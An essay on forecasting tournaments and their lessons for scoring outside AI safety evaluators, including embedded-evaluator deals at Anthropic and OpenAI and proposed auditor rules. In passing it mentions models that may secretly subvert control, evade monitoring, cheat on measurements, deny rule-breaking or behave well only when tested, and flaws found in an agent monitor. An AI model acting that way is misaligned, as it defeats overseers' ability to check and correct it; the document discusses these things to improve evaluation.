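The best-studied tournament began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, had five university teams compete to forecast world events. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament ran until 2015 and that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

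*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project had 2,246 participants and 85 scored questions in the first year, and 1,648 participants and 114 scored questions in the second. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose or leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers at any time. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year or $250 in the second, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard.

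The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, with or without training. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the researchers called the 60 best forecasters, roughly the top 2%, "superforecasters" and put them in five elite teams.

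The table gives average Brier scores in the second year. Mellers and colleagues used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, so answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it would score on the 0-to-1 version.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
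| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the score by 0.03 or 0.04 and teamwork lowered it by 0.07 or 0.08. The teamwork figure probably includes some effect of training, because teams were also taught how to criticise and explain forecasts. These are raw scores, and people chose which questions to answer, but training and teamwork still helped when the researchers compared forecasters on the same questions.

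Better forecasting methods can still give worse forecasts of a single event. In 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31 (lower is better). A client who judged evaluators by one memorable incident could easily hire the less accurate ones.

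### An hour of training and a year of practice

Training helped in all four years of the tournament. Chang and colleagues, in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), compared trained and untrained people who worked alone:

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

People trained at the start and then forecast for eight to ten months, so a single session evidently helped for most of a year. It is less clear that the benefit would last four years without a refresher, because the researchers kept revising the course and returning forecasters stayed in the trained group.

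Experience improved accuracy much less than training did. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39, while trained veterans scored 0.34 and trained newcomers 0.35. In the third year, untrained veterans did slightly worse than untrained newcomers, although some of those newcomers had already forecast for rival teams.

The best veterans had left to become superforecasters, which might have hidden some learning, but it can't have hidden much. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.08, so removing the top 2% would worsen the average by only about 0.004, whereas training improved it by 0.05 that year. The groups were also small, so a real gain from experience of about 0.02, somewhat under half the effect of training, could have gone unnoticed.

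This result is discouraging for anyone who expects AI evaluators to improve through practice alone. The forecasters had no client, received clear scores and answered dozens of questions a year, yet they learned less from a year of this than from 45 minutes of instruction. The result fits Bonner and Walker's finding that auditors need more than the right answers to learn from practice.

Chang and colleagues also found that forecasters became more accurate over the course of each year. That could be learning, but questions usually get easier as their deadlines approach. Untrained people working alone improved from 0.46 to 0.26 between a question's first and last weeks, a far larger change than training produced.

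In three of the four years, people who revised their forecasts on each question more often were more accurate, which is better evidence that effort matters. But they chose how often to revise, and keen forecasters may have been better for other reasons. In the fourth year, trained forecasters' most accurate forecasts tended to be those they explained by comparison with similar past events.

### How much of the superforecasters' lead was selection?

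The 60 best forecasters of the first year did not fall back towards the average in the second. They would have if they had merely been lucky, so they must have had some skill to begin with. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the project's forecasters, also found that individual differences in accuracy were surprisingly consistent over two years.

But all 60 joined elite teams at once, so the study cannot show how well they would have done otherwise. If forecasters normally keep half of any lead from one year to the next, selection would explain half of a lead that didn't shrink, and the new conditions would explain the rest. If they normally keep 80%, selection would explain 80%. Leaving a random 30 of the 60 in their old groups would have allowed a direct comparison.

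The new conditions led superforecasters to work more. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions instead of 61. Frequent revision improves a score that counts every day a question is open, but it doesn't explain the whole lead, because superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week, when there was little to revise. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of elite teams were also more likely to share news and ask each other questions.

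Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues followed superforecasters for another year in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). The superforecasters' accuracy again did not fall towards the average, and the researchers concluded that the project had partly discovered superforecasters and partly created them. That seems right, but the proportions are unknown. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that the researchers chose the 2% cut-off themselves, so it doesn't mark a natural boundary between gifted people and everyone else.

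### Experts whom nobody had scored

Tetlock's earlier results were much less encouraging. Starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Tetlock and Gardner recall in *Superforecasting* that the average expert did little better than random guessing. Years of experience made little difference, and famous experts were, if anything, less accurate than obscure ones.

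The later tournament's results differed partly because its questions were shorter-term. Many of Tetlock's experts were forecasting years ahead, while the Good Judgment Project's questions closed after about three months on average. The experts' careers also didn't depend on their accuracy. A television producer can tell at once whether a guest is confident and interesting, but hardly anyone checks years later whether the guest was right.

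In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue that ordinary debate lets people hide failed forecasts. Someone who says a war "could" happen can claim to have been right whether or not it does. METR could do the same with its report on rogue deployments, which used the word "plausibly".

Experience made little difference in either project, though. Veteran pundits were no more accurate than less experienced ones, and veteran forecasters were hardly more accurate than newcomers. The Good Judgment Project did better because it trained people, put them in teams and picked out those with the best scores. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 ways to identify good forecasters. Past accuracy was generally the best guide, and expertise of the kind listed on a CV was among the weakest.

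### Forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on one of the threats. By 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

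| What AI systems achieved by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

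Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four failures are not independent, because similar advances in language models lay behind all four results. A forecaster who underestimated those advances would probably have got all four wrong.

The experts' advantage on AI may not reflect better judgment either. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there they were less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who work in a field may tend to expect a lot from it, which would make their forecasts more accurate than other people's only when progress is fast.

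Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individually they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. An AI evaluator's forecasts should therefore be compared with the same two rules. METR's forecast in November 2025 was itself mainly an extension of a trend, so its apparent success is better evidence that the trend was reliable than that METR's judgment was good.

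### Did the forecasters update enough?

Forecasters who have learned from underestimating AI progress should afterwards err about equally often in both directions, but so far they seem to have kept underestimating it. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts had thought AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. In 2026 the institute again concluded, from recent benchmark results, that the median expert on its regular AI panel was substantially underestimating progress.

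Three different groups of people made these forecasts, so the pattern may not show slow learning. If each group had been equally likely to guess too high or too low, all three would have been too low one time in eight. Surprisingly fast progress is also more newsworthy than a forecast that came true, so the examples people remember may not be typical.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel allows a better test because it surveys the same group repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the first repeat of a question the panel answered in summer 2025. The repeat can show whether people changed their minds, but not yet whether they changed them enough, because the survey was largely about AI's long-term abilities and effects. Among those who expected artificial general intelligence this century, on a demanding definition, the median date was 2050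 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than experts. They may have updated more since then, but the panels and questions were different.

Reasonable people could see the same results and differ widely on how much to update, depending on whether they treat the results as separate evidence. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 saw a 10% chance of fast AI progress, and thought each of the four results in the table had an 80% chance of happening if progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow. The forecaster would have given each result a 12.5% chance, close to the superforecasters' average. After one such result, the forecaster should raise the chance of fast progress to 64%. All four should raise it to almost 100% if they counted as separate evidence, but only to about 64% if they were one surprise reported four times.

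### What paid evaluators could borrow

AI evaluators paid by developers could still write down probabilities with dates, as forecasters do. If Apollo Research had attached ten such forecasts to each of its 16 listed assessments, it would now have 160 forecasts. The Good Judgment Project scored 199 questions in its first two years. Ten forecasts about one model would tend to be right or wrong together, so Apollo's 160 forecasts would provide less information than the project's 199 questions, but still far more than 16 verbal opinions.

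Someone other than the evaluator should write the questions and decide the answers. An evaluator that chose its own questions could include a hundred events that everyone knew were very unlikely, answer 1% each time and get an almost perfect score. It would be fairer to give the same questions to a few skilled forecasters who had only public information about the model. The gap between their scores and the evaluator's would show how much the evaluator's access and expertise had added.

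The evaluator should also answer before it sees the developer's own estimate, because otherwise it could score respectably by copying it. In July 2026 the institute claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting skill. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, objected that on some questions the test supplies a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. By August, 442 of the forecasters with enough results to check had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. A forecaster could get a respectable score just by copying the price.

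Forecasting questions need exact definitions as well as dates. Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether METR would measure a time horizon of at least 24 hours for an OpenAI model by the end of June. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was well below 24 hours or far above it, depending on whether cheating counted as success. Without a rule about cheating, forecasters who said yes and forecasters who said no could both have claimed to be right.

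### Rare, distant and prevented harms

Scoring works poorly for the disasters that matter most. Suppose the true risk is 1% per model, and one evaluator says 1% while another says 0.1%. If 100 models lead to one disaster, the accurate evaluator has a Brier score of 0.0099 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better) and the overconfident one has 0.00998. The scores differ by less than 1%, even though the second evaluator understated the risk tenfold. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would separate them better, at 0.056 and 0.070, but it would still require 100 models and a disaster.

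Some answers will also arrive too late to be useful. The next results from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030, and some of its forecasts concern the year 2100. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risks, so an evaluator's success at predicting next year's incidents would be weak support for its opinion on human extinction.

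Atanasov and Himmelstein describe scoring forecasters before the outcomes are known by measuring how far each forecast lies from the group's average. This can identify careless forecasters, but it would have penalized those who were right about AI. The superforecasters' average for the Olympiad gold medal was 2.3%. Someone who said 30% would have had a penalty of about 0.08, and someone who said 2% would have had almost none. Their actual Brier scores were 0.49 and 0.96, so the forecaster with the larger penalty was much more accurate. Evaluators scored this way would also have the same reason as young stock analysts to follow the consensus.

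Warnings that lead a developer to prevent the harm are also hard to score. Forecasters could estimate the probability of harm if the developer changes nothing, and the IARPA tournament included some conditional questions, but these forecasts could not be scored if the developer repaired the model. Keeping a copy of the unrepaired model and asking forecasters what testers will find in it would partly solve this problem.

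### One opinion as two questions

Apollo Research's conclusion that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming is a typical opinion that nobody can score. For a new model, an evaluator could replace such a statement with answers to two questions:

- **Retest:** By 31 March 2027, will a team that the developer does not pay run a saved copy of this model 1,000 times on an agreed set of tasks and record at least ten runs in which it breaks a stated rule and then denies it?
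- **Incident:** By 31 December 2027, will the developer, a court or a government agency have confirmed that this model evaded monitoring during ordinary use and caused at least $1 million of damage?

An evaluator might give a probability of 15% for the retest question and 2% for the incident question. The organisers would cancel the retest question if the other team could not run the tests, so that a lack of money or access would not count as good behaviour.

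The retest gives a quick answer and still works if the developer repairs the released model, but the model may recognise the test and behave well. The incident question avoids this problem because it concerns ordinary use, but its answer depends on what companies disclose. Google, for example, waited until September to confirm what Gemini had done in May, so a question with a deadline at the end of June would have had the wrong answer for months. The organisers should wait perhaps a year after the deadline before settling on "no", and should correct the score if an incident comes to light later.

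## Embedded evaluators and the first rules for AI auditors

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had made the case for this in September. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

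An embedded evaluator could also compare its predictions with outcomes that outsiders seldom see. If it predicted in December that a model would not try to evade monitoring, it could check January's logs for attempts. The evaluator's contract determines how much of this information it gets and how much anyone else can use.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies,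 but it generally tries to share such details when a question is important enough. The six may not share their work even with METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has publication rights similar to the middle tier's and access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

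These terms weaken one incentive to please the developer, because Anthropic cannot suppress an unwelcome report. The lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, offers no such protection. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to do careful work but also to avoid displeasing Anthropic.

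### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. If it did, those vulnerabilities were probably real, but the patches don't show how many others the evaluators missed.

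On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly subvert their developers' attempts to align or control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will monitor training runs and help fix problems.

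| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | None, by METR's policy | Unclear | None, by METR's policy | None; OpenAI pays for computing | Unclear |
| Choice of staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI must approve them | Unclear |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods | One large training run | A few models and selected tests | Models and training runs |
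| Publication | No veto | Two reports | Findings | One report, on released models only | Some findings |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information; Transluce can explain the effect | Confidential information |
| Cooling-off period | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
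| Length | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks | Unclear |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff will see at least one internal-only model, but the agreement prevents them from publishing results on such models. If they found serious deception in that model but not in the released ones, the public report would describe only the released ones. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, but outsiders will not be able to score them for accuracy.

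Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. It will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which should help anyone who later judges Transluce's record.

Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rules on conversations are stricter. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only its employees have.

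### Who is paid

Transluce and METR have the clearest positions on payment. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace. METR accepts no fees from AI companies. Both still need the developer's permission to return, and Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027. The supply-chain audits suggested that control over the auditor may matter more than the fee, and OpenAI keeps that control in the pilot because it approves Transluce's staff and access requests.

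It is less clear whether Apollo is paid. OpenAI has said that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and Apollo has had commercial contracts with AI developers before, so a fee would be unsurprising. Apollo has also announced that it is changing from a non-profit into a public benefit corporation, which can make a profit while pursuing a stated social purpose. The change may give Apollo more reason to keep commercial clients, though it does not make Apollo's findings less accurate.

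Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might later sell itself to a developer has a far larger financial interest in staying on good terms with it than one hoping for another evaluation contract.

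Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, which addresses some of the same concerns. But an evaluator who meets these conditions could still take a job there later, and none of the agreements is known to include a cooling-off period. The narrow ban that Kempf suggested for rating analysts could be adapted to bar evaluators only from joining the developer they have just assessed.

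### Three dismissals

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 8 October, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published an open letter saying that their dismissals might discourage employees from cooperating. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

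Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

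OpenAI rejects this explanation. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

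Nobody outside OpenAI can judge who is right, because the company has not published its evidence. But employees may become more cautious even if the dismissals were justified, since they do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. That would make evaluators less accurate. During the Hugging Face investigation, for example, having people to ask helped METR's team correct an error.

### Access like an employee's?

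Critics soon concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

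Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that each evaluator had different terms, and pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Different terms are reasonable if the evaluators do different jobs, but they make it harder to compare the evaluators' accuracy.

OpenAI replied that no standard yet exists for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to allow, but he agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

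Within three weeks, Apollo was less positive. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said in early December that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused (Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026)).

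The dispute matters because Apollo's four questions cover much more than one stage of training. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research also promises to examine whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models attempt it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A model could behave well in the training run that Apollo sees and badly when OpenAI's staff use it. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

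Such a report would be an honest abstention, more useful than a confident verdict based on thin evidence. Meinke's public complaint suggests that Apollo is willing to criticise a developer it has often worked with. But if OpenAI can narrow an evaluator's access until no conclusion is possible, the evaluator's record will have the same kind of gaps as the European platform auditors' records.

### What the rules ask of auditors

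In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers outside auditors as well as internal controls. OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by choosing a weak auditor or giving a good one too little access.

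Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an auditor every year. This guarantees a regular series of judgments, but not that anyone will score them. Detecting a halving of the miss rate would also take roughly 200 audits in each of two periods, and with ten developers, the first 200 would take 20 years.

Two California bills take different approaches to AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, would create a public register in its 2025 version. Auditors would have to enrol before conducting any AI audit required by state law, and members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The audited company would receive the audit report. The register could expose dishonest auditors, but an honest auditor who repeatedly missed serious faults could keep a clean entry, because missing a fault is not misconduct.

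SB 813, as introduced in 2025, comes closer to checking accuracy. It would let California's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. These organisations would have to describe their testing methods when they apply, remain independent of the AI industry, and report to the state each year. The attorney general could withdraw an organisation's authority if, among other reasons, a model it had certified caused significant harm.

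A rule based on a single harmful event would be a crude test of skill. If every certified model has a 1% chance of causing such harm, an organisation that certifies 50 models has about a 39% chance of at least one disaster, while an equally accurate one that certifies five has about a 5% chance. The rule also counts misses but not false alarms, so, like the threat of lawsuits against rating agencies after 2010, it could lead certifiers to refuse too often. Developers might press them to approve more models, because the original bill would have made a certificate a defence in some lawsuits, and therefore valuable even if it contained little information.

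The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in testing models, and adequate information security.

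The code's criterion is therefore experience rather than past accuracy. That is understandable when hardly any evaluator has a scored record, but years of practice predicted accuracy poorly among forecasters and only modestly among stock analysts. Under a more promising provision, developers are expected to include available reports from outside evaluators in their submissions to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. The office could keep these judgments, with their dates, and compare them with later incidents, even if the public saw only summaries.

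Evaluators have also begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. But two evaluators could both meet the standard and still differ greatly in how accurate they are.

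Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI assurance levels with a similar purpose. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. A high level would mean that the auditor had a good chance of finding the truth. Readers could see how often an evaluator had done so from its past results at the same level.

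These rules mostly concern who may audit, for whom and with what access. The original SB 813 is the only one that clearly ties an auditor's authority to later outcomes, and the only outcome it covers is whether harm occurred. A regulator could cheaply add a better test by requiring auditors to attach dated probabilities to their main conclusions, then publishing scores for how accurate those probabilities were.

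### The first results

The most important result so far comes from METR, whose investigators had deep access to Anthropic and studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It is not clear whether they worked under the October agreement. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

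The new estimate supports an objection METR raised in its May review of Anthropic's risk report, that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Pointing out a possibility is easier than forecasting one, though, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of that range barely reaches the bottom of METR's interval. If METR is right, the evaluators erred in the same direction as the forecasters who underestimated AI progress, and better access helped correct the error.

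Outsiders cannot yet verify METR's estimate. Public models alone give much weaker evidence of acceleration than a set that includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR says the redactions include some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Once Anthropic releases the models, other testers could check whether they fit the faster trend. Checking how much of the acceleration came from AI would be harder, because that requires the company's internal records.

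SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and METR and Redwood have published their summary of OpenAI's monitoring system. Apollo's two reports and Transluce's review are still to come. Apollo's findings on internal use may be the easiest to score. If Apollo reports that models did not attempt subversion during a given period, someone could later disprove this by finding an attempt in the logs, though finding none would not confirm it.

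The agreements could therefore produce useful records, but mostly inside the companies. Forecasts could still be scored without breaking confidentiality if, for example, Transluce gave OpenAI's safety committee a sealed list of probabilities about an internal-only model, with a date and a clear test for each. Once OpenAI released the model, independent testers could run the tests and Transluce could publish its score. OpenAI would have to agree beforehand to open the list whatever the results, because otherwise it could release only the forecasts that made its evaluator or its model look good.
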